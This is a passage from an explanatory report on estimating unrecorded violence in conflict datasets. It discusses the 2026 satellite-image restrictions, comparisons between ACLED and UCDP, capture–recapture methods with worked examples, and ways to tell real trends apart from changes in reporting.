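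The cause of the network failure makes little difference to this arithmetic. Coverage is low in violent weeks whether a government cut the network to hide killings or confuse its enemies, or shelling destroyed the cables.

Which events get recorded during an internet shutdown depends on how else news gets out. In Iran, the internet was down from the first day of the US and Israeli strikes, 28 February 2026. Coast FM's *What satellite images reveal about war in Iran* (2026), published five days later, described satellite images as one of the few remaining ways to find out what was happening. The next day, the supply of satellite images began to slow too.

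Losing two channels at once can be much worse than the sum of the separate losses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that phone videos reveal 50% of strikes and satellites 40%, independently of each other, so that together they reveal 70%. Cutting the phones lowers coverage by 30 percentage points and withholding the satellite images lowers it by 20, and either loss alone leaves a usable record. Losing both lowers coverage by all 70 points, compared with 50 for the two separate losses added together.

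### Satellite images of the 2026 Iran war

Much of the satellite imagery journalists use comes from one company, Planet Labs of San Francisco, whose more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. Before the restrictions, its images reached customers almost immediately. Within days of the first strikes, news organisations had used commercial satellite images to show damage at American bases and investigate an attack on an Iranian elementary school that killed 175 people.

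| 2026 | What Planet did | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Delayed new images by four days | Gulf states, Iraq and adjacent conflict zones |
| About 10 March | Lengthened the delay to fourteen days | Added Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Withheld images indefinitely, back to 9 March | Iran and the wider conflict region |
| Early July | Restored public access to images taken since 9 March | Middle East archive |
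| November | Still limited access | Parts of the region, including Gaza and southern Lebanon |

According to Planet's message to clients, quoted by Al-Monitor (2026), the four-day delay explicitly excluded Iran, which the longer delay covered. Planet said both delays were meant to keep Iran from using the images to target allied forces and civilians, and that it had consulted experts inside and outside government. In April, Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Planet said it would release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

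Vantor (formerly Maxar), Planet's main American competitor, was also withholding images, but told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. In March, it had said in an email quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* that no government or third party had mandated its controls. The two largest US suppliers therefore restricted images of the same region in the same weeks, Planet by request and Vantor under its own policy, according to the companies.

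A fourteen-day delay in releasing images mostly makes a record late. The first images to emerge under that delay showed ships on fire in an Iranian port and destroyed buildings at American bases, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Until then, little news had come out about damage inside closed military sites. With an indefinite hold, however, nobody can tell whether or when the missing part of the record will arrive. The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick told Columbia Journalism Review that the most valuable images are those from the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the two sides still dispute what happened.

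Investigators found substitutes, though these don't show the same events. The European Union's Copernicus programme publishes free images, and Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, used radar data from one of its satellites to map damage across Iran and the Gulf. Others bought single sharp images from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each. The best free optical images have pixels about ten metres wide, so they can show a flattened neighbourhood or a burning oil depot, but not a tank, which covers only a pixel or two. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, summarises a New York Times opinion video on what investigators lost, including the ability to tell what kind of building a strike destroyed and which weapon was used. A record compiled from free images would include most of the large-scale destruction but miss the small targets.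 Access to free images isn't guaranteed either. Columbro reports that in July Copernicus delayed its images of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours after a request from the US government.

Events hidden in this way can later be recovered in bulk and dated correctly, because the satellites kept taking pictures. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) reported in early July that Planet had released roughly 250,000 high-resolution images, which it said showed destruction at nearly 800 military sites. *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), from the trade publication SatNews, reported at the same time that the archive restrictions had ended.

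CNA's *BBC：衛星影像揭露 開戰來伊朗逾50處軍事設施受損* (2026) reported on 12 June, while Planet was still withholding images, that the BBC's verification team had found damage at more than 50 Iranian military facilities. The 800 sites in the later release don't necessarily mean that known damage rose sixteenfold, because 800 is probably the number of places in the pictures, not the number damaged. The BBC's analysis of the release concentrated on two areas, Esfahan and Bushehr, so it can't have produced a damage count for the whole country. The BBC also counted different things in June and July. The 50 facilities in June included whole bases, but in July it found at least 60 heavily damaged "facilities" at a single air base near Esfahan, which must mean buildings. The release surely raised the detection share for March to June, but these figures can't show by how much.

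The July release did not end the restrictions. By mid-November, according to Abdel-Ghani, limits by US companies covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no American forces are officially stationed. On 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) named Gaza and southern Lebanon as areas affected by Planet's limits. Two days later, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported that the companies were still limiting images and that the House Intelligence Committee had asked for a plan to regulate the whole industry. None of these reports explains whether Planet lifted all its limits in July and later imposed new ones, or kept some throughout. The limits were not total, since the photograph above Abdel-Ghani's article is a Planet image of a Saudi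 airport from 18 September. Users of damage counts for the region need to know which areas the compilers could see in each month, because they cannot assume that images were fully available in the second half of 2026.

People in the field disagree about the motive for the indefinite hold. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation, accepted that nobody wants an enemy to use commercial images for targeting, but told Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay already solves that problem. He guessed that the motive was embarrassment. The magazine found no evidence that Iran had used images from any US company, and Iran has images of its own. But US officials and members of Congress still voice concern about targeting, and outsiders can't see the intelligence they rely on. The motive matters to forecasters because it affects which events go unrecorded. A government worried about its troops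 would hide images of their positions, while one worried about embarrassment would also hide damage to schools and homes. Case-by-case releases could then make the visible record unrepresentative.

Restrictions of this kind are likely to recur. In October 2001 the Pentagon bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution. Planet and Maxar limited or delayed images of Gaza from 2023, and in 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with satellite companies to limit images of its territory. US licences for satellite operators let the government order a company to withhold images, a power known as "shutter control". The government has never formally used it, and voluntary requests have been enough without it. Each of these limits came during a war, so satellite coverage tends to fail when there is most to record.

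### What armies hide and what they publish

Armies have the best information about their own losses and strong reasons to withhold it. While Planet was withholding its images, Iran published satellite pictures of more than a hundred successful strikes on sites belonging to the US and its partners, many of which were missing from public tallies. Reporters at The Washington Post compared these pictures with the most recent Planet images they had and with lower-resolution images from Copernicus, and concluded that the Iranian pictures appeared to be genuine. They counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that had been damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026) gives the total of 228 as a minimum.

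Ten of the 228 structures were missing from Iran's pictures, and the reporters found them by searching older Planet images. This small share may understate how much Iran left out, because Planet's public archive at the time ended at 9 March and the search could find only early omissions. Neither source would have shown a later strike that Iran chose not to publish, perhaps because the strike missed its real target.

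The Post's count depended on Iran for evidence of American losses. Vantor, a US company, had released some images to the media, mostly of damage to Iranian sites. In war, each side's losses commonly become public through its enemy, so the record partly reflects how good each side is at publicity. If one army films every hit and the other films few, the second will appear to be losing badly. Armies may also stop publishing just as an operation begins.

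Governments sometimes admit to harm they have caused, even when the admission loses them support. *Strategic Reporting* (Gibilisco and Steinberg, 2023) mathematically models how a government that has killed civilians decides whether to disclose the deaths. The decision depends on what the government expects to gain or lose, so the disclosed cases are a selected sample of all cases. A forecasting model trained on them therefore reflects the government's incentives as well as its conduct. For example, a government has more reason to admit to a strike that reporters or satellites would reveal anyway. If companies stop publishing satellite images, admissions may fall too, and a dataset may lose two sources that looked independent.

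Concealed losses come to light slowly and unevenly. Because many wrecks can be counted only when the front moves, a retreating army's losses tend to be better recorded than those of an army that holds its ground. Deaths become known through families' obituaries and gravestones, which journalists at Mediazona and the BBC's Russian service have used to list Russia's dead in Ukraine by name, often months after they died. Armies also face more pressure to hide their losses as those losses mount.

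## Estimating how much is missing

An estimate of the detection share p has to come from outside the record, for example from an army's log, satellite images, the overlap between two lists, or the judgement of the people who compile the data. Estimates of deaths in the same war can differ widely. *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024, preprint) cites figures for the Bosnian war of 1992–95 that range from about 25,000 to 329,000, and attributes the spread to thin information, double counting, unreliable sources and too much reliance on a single source.

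### Matching the definitions

In 2021 ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths in Mexico, and UCDP recorded 28. If ACLED had found every death and UCDP had been trying to count the same deaths, UCDP would have detected 0.4% of them.

UCDP recorded more than twice as many deaths in Mexico that year as ACLED did, but listed almost none of them as civilians. Civilians made up over 81% of the violent deaths ACLED recorded, so its total was at most about 8,300. The 28 civilian deaths UCDP recorded were 0.15% of its total, which must therefore have been about 18,700. UCDP presumably classified most of these deaths as fighting between cartels, which it treats as conflict between armed groups with no government involved.

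Clionadh Raleigh, ACLED's founder, used the Mexican figures in a 2023 critique of other datasets that she wrote with Roudabeh Kishi and Andrew Linke. Their explanation is that cartels leave much of the killing to small gangs, which journalists often don't name because doing so can get a reporter killed. A dataset that requires an identified perpetrator misses these deaths. They also argue that UCDP fits today's violence into definitions it set long ago, which keeps its data consistent from year to year but gives a poor picture of what is happening on the ground.

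Writing as UCDP's director, Öberg (2025) replies to Raleigh and colleagues in *Measurement Sophistry*. Öberg argues that UCDP sets out to measure three kinds of lethal organised violence, and that the critique faults it for failing to measure political violence in general. If UCDP's definition changed as violence changed, nobody could use it to measure a trend. Öberg also objects that Raleigh and colleagues used ACLED as their benchmark, because testing a dataset's accuracy requires something close to "ground truth", meaning a nearly complete record from an independent source.

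Both parties are defending their own product, but Öberg is right about the measurement. The gap between two datasets with different rules can't be used to estimate p, and neither dataset is complete enough to serve as the true count. Still, some of the Mexican deaths do fit UCDP's definition. A gang that kills civilians on a cartel's orders is an organised group attacking civilians, and UCDP has a category for that. If the researchers leave such a killing out because no report names the gang, they have missed an event that fits their own definition. The gap between 6,739 and 28 therefore reflects both different definitions and missed events, and separating the two would require going through the killings one by one.

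Short of that, a forecaster can keep only the events that both datasets would accept. With ACLED and UCDP, this means dropping ACLED's protests, every event without a death, and pairs of opponents that killed fewer than 25 people in the year. The forecaster also has to compare total deaths, because the two teams differ over which of the dead were civilians.

Definitions also change, and an old correction can then make an estimate worse. Vesco and colleagues describe a 2006 comparison by Restrepo and co-authors, which found far fewer deaths in international datasets than in detailed local data on the war in Colombia. UCDP's count was lower mainly because its definition left out attacks on civilians and the actions of illegal right-wing paramilitary groups. UCDP has since begun to record attacks on civilians, so scaling up its current figures by the old gap would count some deaths twice.

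### Comparing with a fuller record

Once the definitions match, the most direct way to measure p is to find a record whose compilers had much better access than the press and check how much of it the conflict dataset contains.

US forces in Afghanistan kept a log of "significant activities", or SIGACTS. The political scientist Nils Weidmann matched it against UCDP's events, which come largely from news reports, and found that only 53% of the events overlapped. This figure is easy to misuse because an overlap can be a share of either list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that UCDP has 100 deadly events in a province, the log has 250, and 53 are in both. The overlap is then 53% of UCDP's events but only 21% of the log's. The log is incomplete too, because soldiers miss events, for example in districts where they have no post. Some unmatched events may also be the same attack recorded under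 a different date or village.

In a later study, Weidmann found that international news reported only 28.5% of the deadly attacks that insurgents launched in Afghanistan in 2008, so there were about three and a half attacks for each one reported. That ratio covers only one country, one year, one kind of attack and one kind of source, and a dataset that also uses local papers and aid agencies' reports should do better. In Colombia, Guzmán and co-authors estimated that up to 30% of killings of trade unionists between 1999 and 2008 went unreported, which implies a p of at least 0.7. It may be lower for victims such as a villager killed at a roadblock, who may not have colleagues to notice the death or an organisation to complain about it.

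The size of an attack also affects whether it is recorded. Sloboda and co-authors compared Iraq Body Count, which lists violent deaths in Iraq mainly from press reports, with non-press sources. They found that the press tended to miss incidents with few deaths, again as Vesco and colleagues summarise. As a result, the record includes a larger share of deaths than of attacks. In an invented month, two bombings kill 50 people each and eight shootings kill 5 each. The press reports both bombings and three of the shootings, so the record has half the attacks but 115 of the 140 deaths, or 82%. A forecaster who took p = 0.5 from a study of attacks and applied it to deaths would estimate 230 deaths instead of 140.

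Military sources in Iraq had the opposite slant. They mostly recorded dead combatants, while journalists were more likely to report violence that involved civilians. A source that records soldiers' deaths more completely may therefore miss more deaths among everyone else.

The Kosovo Memory Book is probably the closest thing to a complete record. The Humanitarian Law Centre in Belgrade compiled it person by person for 1998–2000, and researchers think it contains nearly all the deaths. Work of this kind is slow and usually has to wait until a war is over. Forecasters can use it to work out p for Kosovo, but not for a war that is still going on.

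Comparisons suggest that coverage is much worse for events without deaths. Öberg cites a study by Croicu and Eck that compared ACLED with the records of the peacekeeping mission in Darfur, whose staff were in the region. No troop movement appeared in both. This result is weak evidence about ACLED's coverage of battles, which are far more newsworthy. Öberg adds that, according to a 2012 article by Raleigh, only 6% of ACLED's events were non-violent, although such events should be many times more common than violent ones.

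A dataset that lists more events doesn't necessarily miss fewer. Software builds GDELT by scanning news reports for words about conflict, and can add millions of events a month that no researcher checks. In 2014 the statistics site FiveThirtyEight used GDELT to map kidnappings in Nigeria and found unusually many around the capital. GDELT places events reported only as "in Nigeria" at the centre of the country, which is roughly where the capital lies. FiveThirtyEight had to apologise. A careful dataset would seem to miss nearly everything if it were compared with a list full of duplicates and sports matches recorded as battles.

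### Satellite images as a second record

Satellites can photograph places reporters can't reach, so their images are an attractive check on press reports. *Advancing conflict research and response through satellite-derived data* (Sticher, Bara and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tests ways to combine satellite and press data in Myanmar and Ukraine. Its results bear on where recorded deaths happened and on violence that death counts leave out, but it doesn't estimate how many deaths are missing.

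Sticher and colleagues studied the attacks on the Rohingya in Myanmar's Rakhine State in 2017. At the height of the killing, 13% of the recorded deaths had no location more exact than the whole state. Analysts can't map these deaths within the state, and dropping them would understate the violence. Because the attackers usually burned houses in the same operations in which they killed people, the researchers turned to heat readings from NASA satellites for 25 August to 9 September. The readings pointed to the same three sub-districts where the precisely located deaths had occurred, so the researchers concluded that the other 13% had occurred there too. This inference would misplace anyone killed where nothing burned, such as people shot on a road in a fourth sub-district.

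The recorded deaths suggested that the violence dropped off quickly after a week, but satellite images showed the destruction of villages and livelihoods continuing for months, according to News.at's *Forscher wollen Konflikte mit Satellitendaten analysieren* (2026). The killing may have ended because people had fled, and Sticher and colleagues point out that burning empty homes may cause few direct deaths. Alternatively, later killings may have gone unreported because the witnesses had fled. Images of burned roofs are consistent with both explanations. Analysts can use a gap between the two sources to decide which weeks to examine, but not to work out how many deaths to add.

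The Ukraine study used satellite data to measure damage and written sources to establish who held which town and when. Of the populated areas that Russia gained, 70.5% had newly damaged buildings in the month they changed hands, compared with 43.9% of those that Ukraine regained. The study's test statistics imply a sample of roughly 240 areas, so a gap of this size is very unlikely to be due to chance. Among areas with damage, the damage was also heavier in those Russia took. Part of the difference may come from how long the defenders held out, since a town they leave in a day suffers less damage than one they hold for a month.

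Damage detection also has blind spots, some of which it shares with the press. Automated methods that use medium-resolution images detect destruction more easily in towns than in remote areas, where houses are smaller, more scattered and partly hidden by trees. Compilers have also tuned most of these methods to a few well-known wars. Satellite images can't reveal killings that leave no mark on the ground.

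The choice of source can change an estimate a great deal. Deininger's *Using remotely sensed data to assess war induced damage to agricultural cultivation* uses crop maps for 2019–24 to measure the war's effect on crops in close to 10,000 Ukrainian village councils. The predicted loss was three times larger with a satellite measure of the fighting than with one based on media reports. Harvests also fell in councils that the fighting did not directly affect.

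### Capture–recapture

When no fuller record exists, researchers can sometimes use two incomplete lists to estimate what is missing. Biologists developed the idea to count fish. They net some, mark them, put them back, and see how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that list A has 60 killings in a province, list B has 50, and 30 killings are on both. List B works as a test of list A, because A caught 30 of B's 50 killings, or 60%. If A was as likely to catch a killing on B's list as any other killing, then it caught 60% of all killings, and its 60 entries are 60% of 100. In symbols, with N for the true count and A and B for the lengths of the lists:

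overlap / B = A / N, and so N = A × B / overlap

Here the estimate is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100 killings. The two lists together contain 80 different killings, so an estimated 20 are missing from both.

The lists have to cover the same period, area and kind of event. An analyst also has to match entries correctly, which is fairly easy for named victims and hard for "shelling near the village, several dead". If the analyst fails to match 3 of the 30 shared killings, the overlap drops to 27 and the estimate rises to 111. Such failures are probably most common in remote places. Vesco and colleagues cite Croicu and Kreutz's finding that UCDP's entries become less precise farther from internet access.

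The assumption that fails most often is that a killing's chance of appearing on one list doesn't depend on whether it appears on the other. Newspapers and human rights groups both hear about a murdered politician. Otto found in UCDP's Afghan data for 2009 that the killing of a political figure was more likely to be recorded than that of an unknown citizen. When both lists favour the same victims, they overlap too much and the estimate of total killings is too low. ACLED and UCDP are a poor pair because both draw heavily on the press. Sticher and colleagues remark that comparing event datasets with one another only highlights their varied blind spots.

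A blackout is an extreme case of the same problem. In an invented war, 500 attacks happen in an open area and 300 in an area that one side has closed to outsiders. List A includes 80% of the attacks in the open area and list B includes 60%. In the closed area, each includes 10%. Within each area, the lists are independent.

| | Open area | Closed area | Whole war |
|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 500 | 300 | 800 |
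| List A | 400 | 30 | 430 |
| List B | 300 | 30 | 330 |
| On both lists | 240 | 3 | 243 |
| A × B / overlap | 500 | 300 | 584 |

The formula gives the right answer for each area but too low a total for the whole war. If the lists were independent across all 800 attacks, they would share about 177. They share 243, because both find most of their attacks in the same place. The analyst takes this large overlap as a sign that the lists are nearly complete, and adds only 67 attacks to the 517 that the two lists contain between them, when 283 are missing.

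One remedy is to estimate each area separately, as in the last row, but the closed area's estimate then rests on only three shared attacks. Two lists of 30 drawn at random from 300 attacks will share exactly three only about a quarter of the time. One shared attack gives an estimate of 900, five give 180, and none leaves the estimate undefined. Chance alone will produce an overlap of at most one or at least five roughly a third of the time. The analyst also has to know where the border between the areas ran in each week.

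A better remedy is a list with even coverage, and only one list needs it. Suppose list B came from a household survey that caught 30% of attacks everywhere, including the closed area. It would have 150 attacks from the open area and 90 from the closed one, and would share 120 and 9 of them, respectively, with list A. The estimate would then be 430 × 240 / 129 = 800, which is the true total, even though list A is as uneven as before. A forecaster choosing a second list should therefore prefer a short one with even coverage to a long one from the capital's newspapers.

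The formula can also overestimate the total. Suppose the government and the rebels each control an area where 400 attacks took place. A list from the government side includes 80% of the attacks in its own area and 20% of those in the other, and a list from the rebel side does the reverse. Each list has 400 entries and they share 128, so the formula gives 1,250 attacks when there were 800. Something like this could happen in Syria, where Price and co-authors found that human rights groups were more present in areas held by one side and documented violence there more completely.

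With three lists, an analyst can check whether two of them, A and B, depend on each other by counting how many of the killings on list C appear on both, on only one, or on neither. For example, C might have 100 killings, of which 40 are on both A and B, 20 are on A but not B, 10 are on B but not A, and 30 are on neither. A includes 40 of the 50 that are on B but only 20 of the 50 that are not, so the two lists clearly tend to include the same victims. One way to measure how strongly is to calculate (40 × 30) / (20 × 10), which is 6 here and would be about 1 if the lists were independent.

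Suppose that, of the killings not on C, 20 are on both A and B, 30 on A alone and 20 on B alone. If A and B are independent for these killings, the number on none of the three lists is 30 × 20 / 20 = 30. If A and B depend on each other as much as they do within C, it is six times that, or 180. Studies of real wars fit models of this sort to several lists at once, and Gohdes's work on the Syrian internet outages relied on overlaps between several groups' lists. The models still have to assume something about how all the lists jointly depend on one another, and no list can be used to test that assumption.

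### Asking the people who code the data

UCDP's low and high estimates of the deaths in an event are not a margin of error. For about half the entries, the low estimate equals the best estimate. In about 1%, the high estimate is lower than the best because of the way UCDP subtracts deaths it has already counted elsewhere. Some entries have a best estimate of zero and a high estimate above zero, which means UCDP was unsure who was fighting or what kind of violence it was.

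*The underreported death toll of wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the 2024 preprint, replaces these figures with a distribution of plausible death tolls for any event UCDP has recorded. The distribution is based on a survey of UCDP's own coders, the researchers who turn reports into entries. According to the preprint, 15 coders attended a workshop, and 13 of them then filled in a questionnaire in May and June 2023, each working alone. For each of 19 possible recorded death tolls, from 0 to 100,000, the questionnaire asked how likely the true number was to lie in each of several ranges.

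One coder's answers, for an event with 13 recorded deaths in a war with good press coverage, came out like this after rescaling:

| True number of deaths | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1–3 | 2% |
| 4–12 | 12% |
| exactly 13 | 64% |
| 14–24 | 19% |
| 25–50 | 1.5% |
| more than 50 | 1% |

This coder's average is about 14, so the correction is small. Much of what coders know is about their own rules. For example, UCDP enters 3 when a report says that "many" people died, so a recorded 3 often means three or more, while a recorded 4 usually means four.

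Vesco and colleagues then fitted a curve that reproduces such answers and extends to death tolls the survey didn't ask about. It combines a spike at the recorded number with a skewed bell curve (a Gumbel distribution). According to the preprint, the coders think events that UCDP records with one death killed about two people on average, and events recorded with 100 deaths killed around 30% more than that. Above roughly 23,000 deaths, they think UCDP's best estimate is slightly too high on average.

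The correction is proportionally smaller for larger events, so the same recorded total can correspond to different numbers of missing deaths. Ten battles with 100 recorded deaths each would be corrected to about 1,300 deaths, and a thousand shootings with one recorded death each to about 2,000. If a war moves from large battles to scattered drone strikes while its recorded total stays flat, the corrected total goes up.

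The correction applies only to events that UCDP has already recorded, so it cannot account for a massacre that no source mentioned, as Vesco and colleagues acknowledge. It also rests on 13 people's beliefs about their own work, which nobody has checked against a fuller record. For wars involving a government, the best-fitting model also used information about how well covered the conflict was, but Vesco and colleagues left this out so that users can apply the correction to any event. A recorded death in a sealed-off region of Ethiopia, which the coders discussed as one of the most uncertain settings, therefore gets the same correction as one in a country with many reporters.

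### Claims from both armies

Armies' published figures for their own dead and for the enemy's err in different directions. Radford and co-authors (2023) compared almost 5,000 reports of deaths and casualties in the war in Ukraine. According to Vesco and colleagues' summary of the results, Russia had lost more soldiers than Ukraine and under-reported its own deaths by 30%, and each side exaggerated the other's losses.

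If an army admits to 30% fewer deaths than it suffered, the true number is the admitted number divided by 0.7, so 700 admitted deaths mean 1,000. Adding 30% to the 700 would give only 910. The 30% figure comes from a 2023 study, so it describes the early part of the war. If an army understates its own dead and its enemy overstates them, the true number lies between the two claims. The enemy's claim then gives an upper limit, which a list of confirmed losses can't provide. The range is often very wide, and it holds only while both sides keep misreporting in the same directions.

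### The same war under each method

In the invented war with 800 attacks, investigators have compiled a full record for the open area but can't enter the closed one.

| Method | Estimated attacks | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Merge lists A and B | 517 | Attacks on neither list |
| Divide list A by 0.8, its share in the open area | 538 | That coverage in the closed area is far worse |
| Capture–recapture for the whole war | 584 | Most of the closed area |
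| Capture–recapture by area | 800 if the closed-area overlap is 3; 680 if it is 5; 1,400 if it is 1 | Attacks that neither list had any chance of catching |
| Coders' judgement | 517, with more deaths in each | Attacks on neither list |
| Satellite damage | No count, but a map of destroyed buildings | Attacks that left no visible damage |

The estimate in the second row accounts for only 21 of the 283 missing attacks. Most users would make this estimate, because a detection share from a good study of the accessible part of a war looks like solid evidence.

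Capture–recapture by area comes closest, but the example favors it by giving every attack in the closed area the same 10% chance of appearing on each list. Suppose 100 of the 300 attacks took place in villages from which no news gets out. Each list's 30 entries then come from the other 200 attacks, the expected overlap rises from 3 to 4.5, and the estimate for the closed area drops to 200, which leaves out every attack in the silent villages. Satellite images might show that some of those villages had burned, which would at least tell an analyst that 200 is too low, but someone would have to go there and ask to count the dead.

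## Telling a real trend from a change in reporting

When a recorded count changes, an analyst can start by calculating how much the detection share p would have to change to explain all of it. If recorded attacks drop from 100 a month to 40, reporting alone explains the drop only if p fell by 60%. A fall that large is plausible in a district that has just lost its phone network, but hard to believe in a capital full of journalists.

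The direction in which p probably moved matters too. If a phone network fails and recorded attacks rise anyway, the true rise was almost certainly at least as large, because losing the phones doesn't help anyone to report. The killings that Syrian groups documented during internet outages are an example. In the same way, a count that falls just after a dataset gains a source has probably fallen in reality. The hard cases are those in which the record moved the way a change in reporting would have pushed it. (The last few weeks of a series need separate treatment, because they look low until late reports arrive.)

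### Changes in sources and rules

The easiest check is whether the compilers changed their sources or methods when the trend shifted. ACLED publishes a log of known gaps in its data and of sources it has gained or lost. Some of these gaps and source changes are large enough to alter a country's trend line.

| Country | What changed | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Benin | A partner covering the north stopped supplying data in June 2025 | The partner had contributed to about 65% of events |
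| DR Congo | A source in the east went offline in November 2023 | About 25% of events |
| Nigeria | US aid cuts ended a partner's data in March 2025 | About 20% of events, until ACLED filled the gap a year later |
| Somalia | ACLED lost a partner in September 2024 and gained a local network in June 2025 | The network raised weekly events by about 50% |
| Ecuador | ACLED began to include gang violence, from January 2022 onward | No gang violence before that date |
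| Myanmar | In November 2024 ACLED added a news outlet's reports, going back to 2018 | Over 15,000 events and 13,000 deaths |

If nothing replaced the lost partner in Benin, the national count could fall to about 35% of its old level without any change in the violence. The loss alone could therefore explain a fall to one half, but not a fall to one fifth. ACLED names the sources behind each event, so an analyst can count only the events that at least one surviving source reported, before and after June 2025. If that count stays level, losing the partner caused the fall in the national count. If it drops as well, some of the fall is probably real, at least in the places that the surviving sources cover.

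Reporting gaps can also come and go. A source for about 18% of ACLED's events in Cameroon has no data for April 2025, August 2025 or any month from October 2025 on. A monthly chart would tend to dip in April, recover in May and dip again in August, and a model that fits seasonal patterns might treat those dips as seasonal.

ACLED doesn't plan to add Ecuador's earlier gang violence, so a user has to start the series in 2022 or leave gang violence out of it. The Myanmar addition goes back to 2018, so it creates no sudden step within one download, but an analyst who takes October 2024 from an old file and December 2024 from a new one will see a false jump.

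If the log has no entry for the date, the analyst still can't rule out a change in reporting. ACLED can list a partner that stops sending data, but it may never learn that a local reporter has stopped driving to one valley. *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict* (Price and Ball, 2014) also lists tired editors, tighter budgets and lost trust as things that can change coverage, and none of these has a clear date. Coverage in a volunteer-run list can also change when a compiler takes a month off.

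### Sources that fail for different reasons

Agreement between sources is much stronger evidence of a real trend when the sources have different weaknesses. Counts from three newspapers with reporters in the same city will rise and fall together whatever happens in the countryside. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Guatemala by Davenport and Ball that compared newspapers, human rights groups and interviews with witnesses for 1977–1995. Newspapers favoured violence in the cities, human rights groups favoured events with many victims, and the interviews gave a mostly rural picture. If all three had shown killings falling, the fall would have been hard to explain by changes in reporting.

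When the sources disagree, an analyst learns that p has changed for at least one of them, but not which is closer to the truth. The best-studied example is Syria. In *Updated Statistical Analysis of Documentation of Killings in the Syrian Arab Republic*, a report for the United Nations, Price, Gohdes and Ball (2014) merged lists from the government and four Syrian human rights groups. After removing duplicates, they counted 191,369 named people killed between March 2011 and April 2014, which they treat as a minimum.

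Of the 189,739 people on the four human rights groups' lists, 60% were on only one, partly because one group's data stopped in April 2013. Totals for past months also kept growing. In June 2013 the researchers had counted 92,901 killings up to that April, from eight sources. A year later, three of the groups alone had recorded 116,046 for the same 26 months, a quarter more. The total grew because the groups had learned of more deaths and completed the details of others, and the researchers had improved how they matched records.

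How much the groups recorded depended on where they had contacts. They had trouble getting information in Tartus, a coastal province thought loyal to the government, and most killings there appear only on the Violations Documentation Centre's list. But several lists show a large peak in May 2013, the month of an alleged massacre in the town of Banias. As Price and Ball point out, the other lists make the massacre look like an isolated event in a quiet province, while the Centre's list shows killings rising month after month in the year before it.

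Even the rise in the Centre's count might partly reflect a growing network of contacts. Price and Ball say that nobody can tell how many killings the Centre missed, and that the actual number of killings during a small peak on its list in February 2012 could have been as high as during the peak in May 2013.

*Why Just Counting the Dead in Syria Won't Bring Them Justice* (Ball, 2016) compares documented killings in the province of Hama with a capture–recapture estimate of all killings. From December 2012 to January 2013, the documented number fell while the estimate rose. In neighbouring Homs, the two rose and fell together through March. Rebels had launched a major push in mid-December, and Ball suggests that the fighting kept observers out of Hama, or that secret executions increased.

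The January estimate would be too high if the offensive had left each group with contacts on a different side of the front. But heavy fighting was under way, so unrecorded killings are the more likely explanation.

An analyst who has several lists but no statistical model can still track how many killings appear on only one list. In Syria, the number of killings on two or three lists was about the same in July and August 2013, but many more appeared on a single list in August. Price and colleagues would next check whether those extra names all came from the same group or the same province. If they did, the group may have found new contacts there. If they were spread across groups and provinces, killings more likely increased faster than the groups could document them.

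### Large events and small ones

Large attacks are harder to miss, so reporting changes should affect them less. Carpenter and co-authors, cited by Price and Ball, compared Iraq Body Count with the US military's log of the war in Iraq. They found a likely match on the other list for 94.1% of events that killed at least 20 people, but for only 17.4% of single killings. Price and Ball found that nearly a third of the single killings in Iraq Body Count had only one source, and almost none had three or more.

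If the probability p that an event is reported is already near 1 for the largest attacks, it has little room to rise, and only a severe disruption will lower it. So if recorded small events drop by half while large ones hold steady, an analyst should suspect a change in reporting. If both drop by about half, the fall in attacks is probably real.

Counting only large events can mislead in several ways. An armed group that runs short of recruits may change tactics, giving up raids but keeping its car bombs. Large events are rare, so their number varies a lot by chance. The recorded size can be a convention. For example, ACLED enters 10 deaths for Russian claims it can't verify, which would put guesses among the "large" events. In Tartus, a count of large events would have shown the Banias massacre but missed the year of smaller killings before it.

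### Do mobile phones cause violence or reports of it?

Researchers have disagreed in print about the size check. Pierskalla and Hollenbach's *Technology and Collective Action* (2013) divided Africa into squares 55 kilometres across and compared phone coverage maps from the industry's trade association with UCDP's events. Squares with coverage were more likely to have organised violence. They argued that phones let rebels coordinate attacks, keep in touch with scattered units and check that members do their share.

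The result held up in three analyses. The first compared squares while adjusting for other differences between them. The second used regulatory quality and market openness to predict where networks would spread, in case violence was affecting coverage rather than the other way round. The third followed the same squares for three years, which removes the effect of anything that doesn't change, such as a square's distance from the capital. But a new tower lets villagers call a journalist from the same day that it lets rebels call each other, and none of the three analyses can separate those two effects.

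Weidmann (2016), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, argued that better reporting accounted for much of the apparent effect of phone coverage on violence in Africa. He first looked at Afghanistan, where the US military had logged nearly all insurgent attacks, and checked which of them the international news had reported. Attacks were more likely to make the news in areas with phone coverage. Phone coverage seemed to increase violence in the news-based data but had no effect in the military log.

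Africa has no such log, so Weidmann compared attacks of different sizes. An attack that kills 20 people will be reported whether or not the area has phone coverage. If phones only improve reporting, their apparent effect on violence should shrink as attacks get larger, and it did in the African data.

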